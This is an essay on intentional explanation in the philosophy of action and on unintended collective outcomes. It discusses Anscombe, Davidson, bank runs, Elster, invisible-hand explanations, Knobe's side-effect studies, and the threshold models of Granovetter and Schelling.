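# Intentional Explanation of Unintended Collective Outcomes

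## How an intention explains an action

When a depositor withdraws all her savings from a bank, people who know her will usually explain it by saying that she wanted to keep her money and believed the bank was about to fail. Philosophers call this an intentional explanation, which explains behaviour by what the agent was trying to achieve and what the agent believed. People explain one another's behaviour this way all the time, and so do historians, courts and economists. The method is harder to apply to an event that many people produce together. A war, a market crash or a bank run consists largely of actions that can each be explained this way, yet often nobody was trying to bring the event about. How far intentions explain such an event is a question for both philosophy and the social sciences, and answering it first requires an account of how an intention explains a single action.

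The depositor's aim and belief explain her trip only together. Her aim of keeping her money does not explain it alone, since most people with that aim leave their money in the bank. Her belief that the bank was unsound gave her a reason to go only because she wanted to keep her money. The belief does not have to be true, because even if the bank was sound, she went because she thought it was not.

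### Anscombe's question "Why?"

When the depositor sneezes on her way to the counter and then joins a queue, only joining the queue is intentional. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. One person can put this question to another, and O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social" and contrasts it with accounts that begin from mental states and causes.

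The definition threatens to run in a circle, because "reason for acting" and "intentional action" look like terms that explain each other. Anscombe's way out is to go through the answers people give. Some of them turn the question away. If the depositor says of the scuff marks behind her that she did not know she was making them, then she was not making them intentionally. The question also fails for involuntary movements, such as the muscular spasm of someone who is dropping off to sleep. A man who says that he knocked a cup off the table because he was startled has answered a question "Why?", but he has named what Anscombe calls a mental cause, and that is not a reason for acting. Someone who replies "For no particular reason", on the other hand, has accepted the question and merely has nothing to add, so a person who doodles in the queue doodles intentionally. (Anscombe thinks that this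 could not be the only answer anyone ever gave. There would then be no such question, and no intentional action either.)

Many positive answers to the question "Why?" state a further aim. Others mention the past, as when a man kills someone because that person killed his brother, and some only put the act in a certain light, as when someone says he did it out of friendship. Answers that state further aims form a chain. If asked why she is filling in a slip, the depositor will say that she is withdrawing her savings, and if asked why she is doing that, she will say that she is getting the money out before the bank closes. Each answer describes more broadly what she is already doing at the counter. Thompson (1998) points out in the encyclopedia article *Intention* that her reasoning runs in the opposite order, from keeping the money to filling in the slip.

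Anscombe insists that to call the withdrawal intentional is not to mention an extra feature that accompanied it, such as an inner act of will. The depositor still cannot have just any intention she chooses to report. If she accepts that withdrawing the money will not enable her to keep it, she cannot go on withdrawing it in order to keep it.

### Davidson's cause

Six years after Anscombe's book the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which now opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He took a reason to be a pair. One half is a "pro attitude", his catch-all for wanting, valuing, feeling obliged and even having a passing yen. The other half is a belief. A pair counts as the "primary reason" for an action A under a description d only if

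- the agent has a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property, and
- the agent believes that A, under the description d, has that property.

For the depositor, d is "withdrawing my savings" and the property is protecting her money from the bank's failure. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, thinks many of Davidson's opponents could have accepted this much.

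Davidson thought that having an attitude and a belief that fit an action was not enough to explain it. Suppose that the depositor also dislikes the branch manager, who once refused her a loan, and believes that closing her account will annoy him. She now has two pairs of attitude and belief, and both fit the withdrawal. Yet she may have gone only for the money, and her grudge may have had nothing to do with it. Davidson's own example is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks that exercise will help him do so, but who may still be exercising for some other reason. To distinguish "he exercised *and* he had this reason" from "he exercised *because* he had this reason", Davidson added a second condition, that the primary reason causes the action.

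Davidson's claim that reasons cause actions was unpopular in 1963. One objection was that a cause and its effect must be logically independent, whereas wanting to signal a turn and signalling a turn are not. Davidson replied that the logical connection is between the descriptions of the two events. Saying that someone was burned describes the injury by its cause, but the cause is still a separate event. Another objection was that causation requires laws, and no strict law connects fearing for one's savings with going to the bank. Davidson agreed that there is no such law. But a person can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. It is enough that some law covers the two events under some description, perhaps a physical or neurological one without the words "fear" and "savings".

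The two philosophers disagree, then, about the word "because". Both hold that an intentional explanation shows what the agent saw in the act, and both tie the explanation to a particular description of the act. Davidson takes "because" in its ordinary causal sense, and he argues that nothing else distinguishes the reason the depositor acted on from a reason she merely had. Anscombe denies that a motive is a cause, at least in the sense in which a rock causes a window to break. Kietzmann finds an answer to Davidson's argument in Anscombe's work. An agent normally knows what she is doing, and why, without observing herself, and Anscombe calls this practical knowledge. The reason the depositor acted on is the one that figures in that knowledge. If it "causes" the withdrawal, it does so as a formal cause, by making the act the kind of act it is.

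Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are, and his own theory has a problem that he identified himself. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, so his desire and belief cause the movement even though he doesn't loosen his grip intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* lists several attempted repairs, such as requiring that the desire keep guiding the movement while it happens, but reports no agreement on any of them. In Davidson's favour, people do sometimes seem to be wrong about their own reasons. He imagines someone who poisons Charles to save him pain, and who also wants Charles out of the way. This person could be mistaken about which motive they acted on,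 and it is hard to see what the mistake would be about if not a cause. That seems to merit some weight, though Kietzmann would answer that the better reason is the one that also fits the agent's character and biography.

Davidson changed his mind about part of the theory. In 1963 he denied that "the intention with which" someone acts refers to any state of the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he later accepted that a person can intend to do something without yet having taken any step towards it. For example, a depositor who decides on Monday to go to the bank on Friday has that intention all week, before doing anything to carry it out.

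### One act under several descriptions

The puzzle about collective outcomes depends on what it means to explain an action "under a description". Davidson's best-known example is a man who comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. It would be absurd to say that he alerted the prowler for that reason, even though flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same act. Davidson concludes that a reason explains an act only under a certain description, and that it may fail to explain the same act under another.

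Anscombe had already written that the term "intentional" relates to a form of description of events. She returned to the point in a 1965 essay, collected in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe 1981). In her example, a man deliberately writes with a pen and learns to his dismay that it is Smith's. He intended to use the pen, but not to use Smith's pen. She adds that an intention can be vague in ways an act cannot. A man can intend to put a book on the table without intending to put it on any particular spot, although the book has to land on one. Similarly, the depositor intends to get her money but probably does not care which clerk hands it over.

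Acts therefore cannot be sorted into the intentional and the unintentional, because one act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though Polonius is that man and there is only one killing. Davidson's test for whether a person did something requires only that the person did it intentionally under at least one description. An officer who torpedoes a ship he takes for the *Tirpitz*, and so sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*. He has also sunk it if he pressed the button thinking it would call a steward to bring tea. If a wave threw him against the button, the ship still sank, but he did not sink it, because he did nothing intentionally.

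An action can be described by its effects. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of what someone did to include more and more of its consequences. If a man moves his finger and this flicks a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler, then the man flicked the switch, turned on the light and alerted the prowler. Davidson insists that these are all descriptions of one action. Likewise, if a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, her pouring the poison is her killing him, because she has nothing more to do once she has poured it.

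An act can be described by any of its effects, so later events can make new descriptions of it true. They cannot change what the agent intended, which depends on what she wanted and believed when she acted. The depositor reduced the cash the bank had left for everyone else by collecting her savings. Her reason explains why she collected her savings, but it does not give her a reason for draining the bank, which she may never have thought about.

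What a person has done is less clear when the effects of her action come about through other people's decisions. In a footnote, Davidson gives the example of Jones, who intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, which Smith does intentionally. Nobody would say that Jones shot Clifford, but Davidson allows that people may disagree about whether Jones killed him. Suppose a neighbour sees the depositor leaving with her money and decides to fetch his own. She did not withdraw his savings, but she may have helped to start a run, and if so she did it without intending to.

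### The puzzle

Suppose that several thousand people withdraw their savings in the same week, each for the depositor's reason. The bank could have paid any few of them, but it cannot pay them all, and it closes. (How a run feeds on itself is a matter for the discussion of market crashes.) Not one of them wanted the bank to close, and those at the back of the queue lost by it. Here is the puzzle in premises:

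1. An intentional explanation explains only what some agent intended, under a description under which the agent intended it.
2. Nobody intended the collapse of the bank.
3. Therefore no intentional explanation explains the collapse.
4. Yet the collapse consists of withdrawals, and each depositor intended her own.

The conclusion in 3 follows from 1 and 2. Premise 4 contradicts it only if we add an assumption that people tend to make without noticing, that explaining every part of an event is enough to explain the event. Intentions explain every withdrawal, so on that assumption they also explain the collapse.

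Someone might question premise 1, the claim that intentional explanation stops at what somebody intended. The man's wish for light gave him no reason to alert the prowler, but it surely helps explain how the prowler was alerted. If reasons are causes, as Davidson held, they also help cause whatever the resulting actions bring about. The question is then whether an account that starts from a reason and continues through unintended effects still counts as intentional explanation.

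Premise 2, that nobody intended the collapse, would be false if somebody secretly planned the run. Its truth also depends on whether a result that a depositor foresaw but did not aim at counts as intended. Checking each person's intentions separately may not be enough if people can hold an intention together, or if a group can have an intention that none of its members has.

As for premise 4, a collapse may not consist of withdrawals alone. Before the first withdrawal, the bank had promised to pay on demand and had lent out most of the money. Without those two conditions, the same withdrawals would not have amounted to a collapse.

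The remaining unspoken assumption is that explaining the parts explains the whole. Explaining why each of several thousand depositors went to the bank might still not explain why so many went in the same week, or why that was enough to close it.

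## What makes a collective outcome unintended

People who say that nobody intended the collapse of the bank may mean several different things. Suppose again that several thousand depositors take out their savings in one week and the bank closes. Each of these stories could lead someone to call the closure unintended:

- Each depositor thinks that hers is the only large withdrawal that week. The closure is unforeseen.
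- Each can tell from the length of the queue that the bank will close, and she takes her money out anyway. She foresees the closure but does not aim at it.
- The depositors are angry with the bank and mean to close it by emptying its vault. The vault holds out, but the queue frightens the bank's own lenders, who call in their loans, and the bank closes. The depositors get what they aimed at, but by another route.
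- Each depositor, without a word to the others, withdraws her savings to help empty the vault, and it empties. Each aims at the closure, but they do not aim at it jointly.
- Each goes to the bank to make her savings safe. The bank was sound until they all came, and most of them reach the counter too late. The result is the reverse of what each aimed at.

These accounts can overlap, since a result that reverses everyone's aim may be foreseen or unforeseen, but they still call for different explanations. A depositor who went to the bank but would have stayed home had she foreseen the result is in a different position from one who foresaw it and went anyway.

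### Unanticipated and unintended

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in 1936. According to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, sociologists almost unanimously credit this paper with starting their debate about the unintended. Merton asked what prevents people from anticipating the consequences of their actions, and he named five sources:

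1. Ignorance: people do not know enough to work out what will follow.
2. Error: they misjudge the situation, for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again.
3. The "imperious immediacy of interest": they want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any other.
4. Basic values: they act because their values require it, and do not ask what will come of it later.
5. Self-defeating prediction: someone publicly predicts an event, and people respond to the prediction in a way that stops the event from happening.

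(Mica's own list of the five has a sixth entry, complexity, which looks like a form of ignorance.)

Merton's sources explain why people fail to foresee a result, but not why people who foresee it might not intend it. Frank de Zwart (2015), in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences*, objects that social scientists have since replaced Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended", as if the two were synonyms. This leads readers to assume that people did not expect whatever they did not intend, and so to overlook consequences that people expected but did not intend. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, gives an example of such a consequence. The authorities ask everyone to use less water, but most people ignore the request because they correctly expect that most others will ignore it too. They all foresee the drought without intending it.

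### Beliefs that cannot be true of everyone

Hog farmers decide how many animals to raise about a year before they sell them. When the price is high, each farmer expects it to stay high and raises more hogs. The extra hogs reach the market together and the price falls. Every farmer then expects a low price and cuts back, and the resulting shortage drives the price up again. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, thinks there is something irrational in this, because each farmer feels free to change his own output but tacitly assumes that the others will mechanically repeat what they did last year. He cites the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who said that we tend to see other people as younger siblings, less capable of deliberation than we are.

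The farmer's belief would be reasonable if he were the only one acting on it. One farmer who raises a few more hogs hardly moves the price. In *Logic and Society* (1978) Elster used the word "counterfinality", which he took from Jean-Paul Sartre, for cases in which each person acts on a belief that could be true of any one of them but not of all of them. Underneath lies a version of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what holds for each member of a group holds for the whole group. If F(x) stands for "x gets what x is after" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the mistake is to infer

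◇∀x F(x) from ∀x ◇F(x),

or in words, to infer that everyone can succeed at once because anyone can succeed. Elster finds an example in Marx. Every capitalist would like low wages for her own workers, because that keeps her costs down, and high wages for everyone else's workers, because they buy her products. Any one capitalist could have both, but all of them could not. Hollis (1991) gives the M25 motorway around London as an everyday case. It relieved congestion at first, so more drivers took to it, and their belief that the road was empty helped to fill it.

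*Elster, Marx and Methodology* (1989) points out that Elster's definition of counterfinality strictly requires people to end up worse off; failing to gain is not enough. The hog farmers therefore fit the definition only in years of glut, because in years of shortage they get a better price than they expected.

In these cases the agents' reasons explain much of the outcome, because each farmer acts on a mistaken belief that also keeps the cycle going. Elster argues that once the farmers see one another as equally able to think ahead, they will all expect the price at which supply matches demand, and will bring it about by acting on that expectation.

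### An outcome that both foresee and neither wants

Other bad outcomes would happen even if everyone understood them perfectly. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) quotes a textbook illustration of the fallacy of composition, in which someone reasons that because grazing cattle on the commons benefits one farmer, it would benefit all of them. Suppose two herders, A and B, do not make this mistake. They share a pasture, and each can add a cow or leave their herd as it is. An extra cow is worth 3 to its owner, but it eats grass that the other animals need, so each herder, including the owner, loses 2. The first number in each cell is A's gain or loss, and the second is B's.

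| | B adds no cow | B adds a cow |
|---|---|---|
| A adds no cow | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A adds a cow | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B adds no cow, A gets 1 by adding one and 0 by not adding one. If B adds a cow, A gets −1 by adding one and −2 by not adding one. A therefore does better by adding a cow whatever B does, so adding one is A's dominant strategy. The same is true of B. So both add a cow and both lose 1, although each would have lost nothing if neither had added one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result is also an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only their own.

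The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose each added cow benefits its owner by *b* and harms each of *n* herders, owner included, by *c*. Adding a cow improves the owner's position by *b* − *c*, whatever the others do, but if everyone adds one, each herder's position changes by *b* − *nc*. So when *c* < *b* < *nc*, each herder has reason to add a cow, but all are worse off if everyone does. With a thousand herders and a benefit of 3, this happens even if each cow harms each herder by only slightly more than 0.003.

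The herders could draw up the table together the evening before and still add their cows in the morning, as long as they care only about their own herds, meet only once and cannot make binding promises. Elster regards the crucial feature of such cases as the fact that people behave the same way even when they foresee the result. Neither herder adds a cow to make both lose. Each would like to be the only one to add a cow, but knows that this will not happen.

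Elster calls outcomes like the herders' "suboptimal", and he has argued that in many cases counterfinality and suboptimality look identical in people's overt behaviour. That seems right, since someone who only counted the cows could not tell whether the herders had overlooked each other or had understood their situation completely. But the difference matters for what would help. A leaflet explaining the hog cycle might end it, whereas the herders already understand their situation and need an enforceable agreement. *Elster, Marx and Methodology* also insists on the difference, but it describes agents who reason strategically as facing the *intended* consequences of their actions. This goes too far for the herders, who each intended only to add a cow.

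### Tieffenbach's argument

The hog farmers and the herders did not intend what happened to them. Tieffenbach argues that for one important kind of explanation, the invisible-hand explanation, it would not have mattered if they had. Such an explanation shows how separate actions produce a pattern that looks designed but has no designer. Philosophers usually require that the agents not have the pattern in mind. Tieffenbach loosens this requirement step by step to see how much the agents may intend before the account becomes an explanation by design.

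She starts from an account of the end of slavery that John Millar, a Scottish follower of Adam Smith, published in 1771. At first, Millar says, owners had few slaves, who lived near the master's house and worked under his eye. Conquests then brought in many more, and the owners had to house them further away. Slaves whom nobody watched closely produced less, and forcing them to work became expensive. Owners eventually found it cheaper to pay them in proportion to the work they did, and slavery came to an end without any owner having set out to end it. (As history this is wrong, as Tieffenbach notes, since it was states that abolished slavery. Millar was conjecturing about how it might end.)

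Suppose the owners do realise what their decisions will lead to. Tieffenbach thinks the explanation survives, because knowing about a result is different from being moved by it. A doctor may know that a treatment will kill a patient without intending the death. Her first revision therefore lets the agents have the outcome in mind, provided it is not among their reasons. She adds that such knowledge has no causal effect, which seems hasty. An owner who foresaw the end of slavery and dreaded it might have gone on using force. The knowledge has no effect only if the owners would have acted the same way without it, as the herders would.

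Tieffenbach's second revision allows agents even to intend the outcome, so long as it comes about in a way they did not envisage. In a fable by La Fontaine, a father tells his three lazy sons that there is treasure buried in his field. They dig up the whole field and find nothing, but the digging makes the soil so fertile that they grow rich. The sons intended to become rich and did, but they did not become rich intentionally, because it did not happen in the way they had planned. Davidson's climber, whose wish to drop the other man unnerves him so much that he does, is a similar case with a single agent.

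The last step concerns people who aim at an outcome and reach it just as they expected to. Tieffenbach takes her example from the American philosopher David Lewis, who gave an account of conventions in 1969. Drivers do not much mind which side of the road they use, provided that everyone uses the same one. On Lewis's account, driving on the right is a convention if

- everyone does it,
- everyone expects everyone else to do it,
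- everyone prefers to do it on condition that the others do, and
- all of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Drivers can settle on driving on the right because that side stands out, usually because they used it before. A law or a meeting could also have settled the matter, but Lewis argues that a convention needs neither. A driver keeps right mainly because of the oncoming traffic, which makes a fine for driving on the left superfluous. No one designs the outcome, yet the drivers are all trying to end up on the same side, and they succeed in the way they expected. Tieffenbach reasons that if this still counts as an invisible-hand explanation, then the lack of an intention cannot be what defines such explanations. The drivers lack a joint intention, one that they hold as theirs together. Her final account allows agents to aim at the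 outcome and reach it as planned, provided each sees this as something she is doing individually.

Interdependence is not enough for joint action, so the fact that each driver's choice depends closely on the others' does not show that the drivers are acting together. Tieffenbach illustrates this with an example from Kay Mathiesen. Bill and Susan hate each other, and each goes to a play because the other will be there and will have a worse evening for it. Both know all this, but nobody would say that they are going to the play together. Similarly, each player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma is a best response to the other's, but the players are not acting jointly. These examples do not prove that drivers who follow a convention are acting separately, and Tieffenbach claims only to have made that plausible.

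### Searle's graduates and Cowen's question

A case the philosopher John Searle devised in 1990 tests her proposal well. A class of business-school graduates has learned Adam Smith's theory that the best way to help humanity is to pursue one's own selfish interests. Each sets out to help humanity in this way and knows that the others are doing the same. Searle denies that they are acting together. In his view, they would be acting together if they had met on graduation day and made a pact to help humanity by each pursuing their own selfish interests, even if they then did exactly the same things.

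Tieffenbach distinguishes the graduates with a pact from the graduates without one, which is right if the question is whether they had a common plan. But if humanity does benefit, it would be odd to call the benefit unintended in either case, since every graduate was trying to bring it about. Her criterion separates explanations that involve a joint design from those that do not, and she accepts that some outcomes without a joint design are intended. The puzzle about the bank depends on whether anybody intended the outcome, which her criterion does not determine. If thousands of depositors each separately set out to help close the bank, it is no longer plainly true that nobody intended the collapse, even though nobody conspired.

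A graduate can believe that her own career will do humanity a little good, but a depositor whose savings are a thousandth of what is in the vault cannot believe that her withdrawal alone will close the bank. So, on Anscombe's view of what people can intend, she cannot withdraw her savings in order to close the bank alone. She can do so in order to help close it, if she expects enough other people to withdraw theirs.

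Whether she intended the collapse therefore depends on how we describe what she intended. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how detailed a description of the final outcome agents must intend before we classify it as intended. Tieffenbach doubts that this question has a clear answer, because there is a grey area between ignorance and full awareness. She considers it an advantage of her account that it works without one.

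I'm not convinced that it escapes the question.

The argument seems open to objection at its last step, which assumes that drivers intend the convention. A driver coming round a bend wants to be on the same side of the road as the next car. She may expect the whole country to keep right without aiming for it to do so. If so, the convention is an unintended outcome, and Tieffenbach loses the example meant to show that such outcomes can be intended. The better response to Cowen is probably to specify the descriptions under which somebody aimed at the outcome, rather than ask whether it was intended, yes or no.

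### The chairman's side effect

All of this relies on a distinction between what people foresee and what they intend, which ordinary speakers do not always draw where philosophers do. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment instead. Of the people who read about harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about help said that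 he did *not* help it intentionally.

The chairman wants the same thing in both stories, and in both he foresees the side effect and does not care about it. The stories differ only in whether the side effect is bad or good. As part of *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies in many countries, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the chairman's story to nearly 8,000 people and found an even larger difference between responses to the two versions than Knobe had.

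Researchers disagree about why people call some side effects intentional and not others. Knobe argues that people's moral judgement of a side effect influences whether they call it intentional. Edouard Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, found a similar asymmetry without any moral element. In one scenario, a man orders the largest drink in a shop and does not care that it costs a dollar more. In another, he does not care that it comes in a commemorative cup. People were much readier to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally than that he got the cup intentionally. Machery suggests that people treat a drawback that someone knowingly accepts as intentional, whether or not it is a moral one.

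On either explanation, many people would probably say that depositors who knew the bank would fail, and did not care, ruined it intentionally, but the failure would still not be their aim. In both stories the chairman started the programme for profit, and neither the harm nor the help explains why he started it. Knobe's result therefore does not undermine the distinction that intentional explanation needs, between what people act for and what they merely expect. It shows that the word "intentionally" is an unreliable guide to that distinction when the outcome is bad. Knobe's stories also do not test what people would say about a single depositor, who could not have kept the bank open on her own, whereas the chairman could have stopped the programme.

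## How separate intentions add up to one outcome

When several thousand depositors try to withdraw their money and the bank closes, their reasons explain why each of them went to the bank. An explanation of why the bank closed must also include facts that the depositors may not have considered, such as that the bank had lent out most of the money and paid people in the order they arrived. These facts describe an aggregation mechanism, the process by which separate actions combine into a collective outcome. An explanation of an unintended collective outcome always needs both an aggregation mechanism and an account of why each person acted.

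The way separate actions combine into one outcome is often too simple to be worth mentioning. If a thousand visitors each drop a wrapper in a park, the litter is the sum of the wrappers. But an outcome can also depend on the order in which people act, or on exactly how they differ from one another. In those cases, two groups with nearly the same intentions can produce very different outcomes.

### From Mandeville to Hayek

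The idea that people build institutions without meaning to is about three centuries old. In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), Bernard Mandeville treated laws, language and the growth of knowledge as unintended consequences of human action. Aydinonat notes in *Invisible Hand Explanations* (2000) that Mandeville did not consider how they came about. Several Scottish philosophers tried to explain how they did. Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not human design, and Adam Smith supplied the metaphor of the invisible hand.

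In the best-known passage, from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a merchant who prefers domestic to foreign industry for his own security, and makes its produce as valuable as he can for his own gain. Smith writes that an invisible hand leads the merchant to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". The mechanism behind the metaphor is addition, because Smith takes a society's revenue to be the value of everything its industry produces. A merchant who raises the value of his own produce therefore also raises the total.

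The Austrian economist Carl Menger asked in 1883 how institutions that serve the common welfare can arise "without a common will directed toward establishing them". His main example was money. A farmer who brings a goat to market to get a plough may not find a ploughmaker who wants a goat. He does better to swap the goat for something more people will take, such as silver, and then swap the silver for a plough. Others see that this works and copy him, which makes silver easier to trade. Eventually everyone accepts silver and it becomes money, although each trader intended only to make his own trades.

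Friedrich Hayek, a twentieth-century economist in the tradition that Menger founded, applied Ferguson's phrase to law, morals and the market. He also argued that institutions last because groups with useful rules tend to outgrow groups without them, whereas Menger's account covers how one institution began.

### Ullmann-Margalit's two forms

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "invisible-hand explanation" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He required that the people who produce the pattern not have it in mind, a requirement Tieffenbach later loosened. The term does not specify how people's actions produce the pattern, and in *What's Wrong with Invisible-Hand Explanations?*, Hull (1997) considers the character of this mechanism the most important issue about such explanations.

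Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, describes two kinds of process that can produce a pattern. A filtering process eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings, which changes the surroundings of its neighbours, until the adjustments add up to the pattern. For example, every café in a street might be profitable because the unprofitable ones closed (filtering), or because the owners kept changing their prices in response to each other until they all made a profit (equilibrium). The processes can also work together, since the prices the older cafés settle on may determine whether a new one survives.

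The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit published a fuller analysis of invisible-hand explanations in 1978. She distinguished an aggregate form, which explains how a pattern arose, from a functional-evolutionary form, which explains why it persists. Curren (1987) quotes and criticises her analysis at length in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*.

An aggregate explanation starts before the pattern exists, with individuals who have ordinary beliefs and aims and act sensibly on them. It then goes through a series of stages, each of which has to sound like the normal course of events, until the pattern has formed. Ullmann-Margalit gives the origin of banking as one example. Goldsmiths once charged a small fee for keeping other people's gold. Some realised that they did not have to return the same piece of gold to a customer, and later that new deposits roughly balance withdrawals, which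 meant they could lend most of the gold out.

Suppose that a goldsmith holds 100 coins, keeps 10 and lends 90. The borrower spends the 90, and whoever receives them deposits them with another goldsmith, who keeps 9 and lends 81. If this continues, total deposits approach

100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

The customers now have claims to 1,000 coins, although only 100 exist. Each goldsmith only wanted to earn interest, but together they have created money. They have also made a run possible, because they can no longer pay everyone at once.

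For the functional-evolutionary form, Ullmann-Margalit imagines a large-scale process that selects the existing social patterns best adapted to their roles. The sociologist Robert Merton had suggested that the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people, strengthen the group's identity by bringing its scattered members together. On a functional-evolutionary account, the ceremonies persist because they strengthen that identity, regardless of what the dancers believe about rain.

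Ullmann-Margalit's later paper, *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (1997), argues that conservatives' use of the invisible hand against liberals and social planners comes from confusing the two forms. Explaining how an institution arose without a plan does not show that it survived because it was useful. Even proof that it had survived a selection process would not settle whether to leave it alone. As *The Evolution of the Market* points out, such processes favour whatever is good at replicating itself, and success at replication is a poor reason for not interfering.

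Ullmann-Margalit did not keep the two forms entirely apart, since she held that aggregate explanations also help us understand why patterns reinforce themselves and last. Curren objects that this uses one form of explanation for two different purposes. Someone could know the whole history of the goldsmiths and still not know why people use banks today. To explain that, we have to identify the groups whose actions keep the system going (savers, borrowers and banks), show how each group's actions provide what the others need, and find the incentives that keep enough people in each group.

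Curren's other example is a pattern that serves no good purpose. American dealers could legally sell only registered guns, and criminals strongly preferred guns that were not registered in their own names, yet murderers had no trouble finding such guns. According to Curren, frightened householders buy guns and hide them badly, burglars steal the guns, criminals use them, and the violence frightens more householders into buying. His evidence was thin, since he had not seen the relevant studies and relied on what police investigators in New Orleans told him. If he is right, the cycle explains why such murders stay frequent, but not how they became frequent. His objection to Ullmann-Margalit seems correct and doesn't depend on this example.

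### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives a clear example of an outcome that depends on more than the sum of people's motives. In his example, a hundred people are milling around in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others she must see rioting before she joins in. Thresholds reflect people's reasons. Each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, so someone who would enjoy a riot and doesn't much fear arrest has a low threshold, while a cautious person has a high one.

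Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins. This continues until all one hundred are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. The first window still breaks, but nobody else in the square will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

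We can write the process as an equation. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than *x*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd *F*(0.01) is 0.02, so one rioter becomes two. In the altered crowd *F*(0.01) is 0.01, and one rioter remains one.

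Everyone's behaviour in both crowds has an intentional explanation. The woman with threshold 50 wants the same things both times. She riots in the original crowd because fifty others are rioting, which makes it safe enough for her, and she stands still in the altered crowd because only one other person riots. The gap at 1 in the altered crowd's distribution of thresholds explains the difference between the two events. If thresholds are themselves attitudes, then attitudes in a sense still explain everything, but the gap is a fact about how a hundred people's attitudes are distributed. Nobody in the square has to know about it, and it gives nobody a reason to do anything.

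Granovetter uses this example to warn against inferring motives from outcomes. Newspapers would report that a crowd of radicals had rioted in one square, and that a deranged troublemaker had broken a window in the other while solid citizens looked on, even though ninety-nine of the hundred people could be the same in both crowds.

To check whether the result depended on the artificially neat row of thresholds, Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. He varied only their spread, measured by the standard deviation. As the standard deviation approaches about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly one hundred. He admits that the jump has a mathematical explanation but no obvious sociological one.

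Chance also affects the outcome. Imagine a city in which 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and in which crowds of a hundred gather at random. The probability that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0, so that nobody riots, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1, so that only one person riots, is about 0.14. At most one person therefore riots in just over half of all cases, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's mix exactly. Two cities with the same mix of people could have quite different histories of rioting by chance alone.

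The outcome is extremely fragile partly because the model assumes that people never deviate from their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the collective result less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and so easier to predict. This may be because a gap in thresholds is unlikely to stop a real riot for long if one person acting on a whim can close it. In the altered crowd, if anyone breaks a second window on a whim, the two people with threshold 2 join, then the person with threshold 3, and so on until everyone riots.

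### Schelling's checkerboard

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had applied it to people leaving their neighbourhoods. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 pieces of two colours at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. Each piece stands for a resident, whose neighbours are the people on the surrounding squares, at most eight. Every resident wants at least half of her neighbours to be of her own colour. If fewer than half are, she moves to the nearest empty square where at least half would be.

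At the start, 43 residents were discontented, and Schelling moved pieces by hand until nobody wanted to move. Each move alters two neighbourhoods, so one move can lead to others. Suppose a black resident is content with two black neighbours and two white ones. If one of the black neighbours moves away, only one of her three remaining neighbours is black, so she leaves too. Her arrival somewhere else may put a white resident there in the minority.

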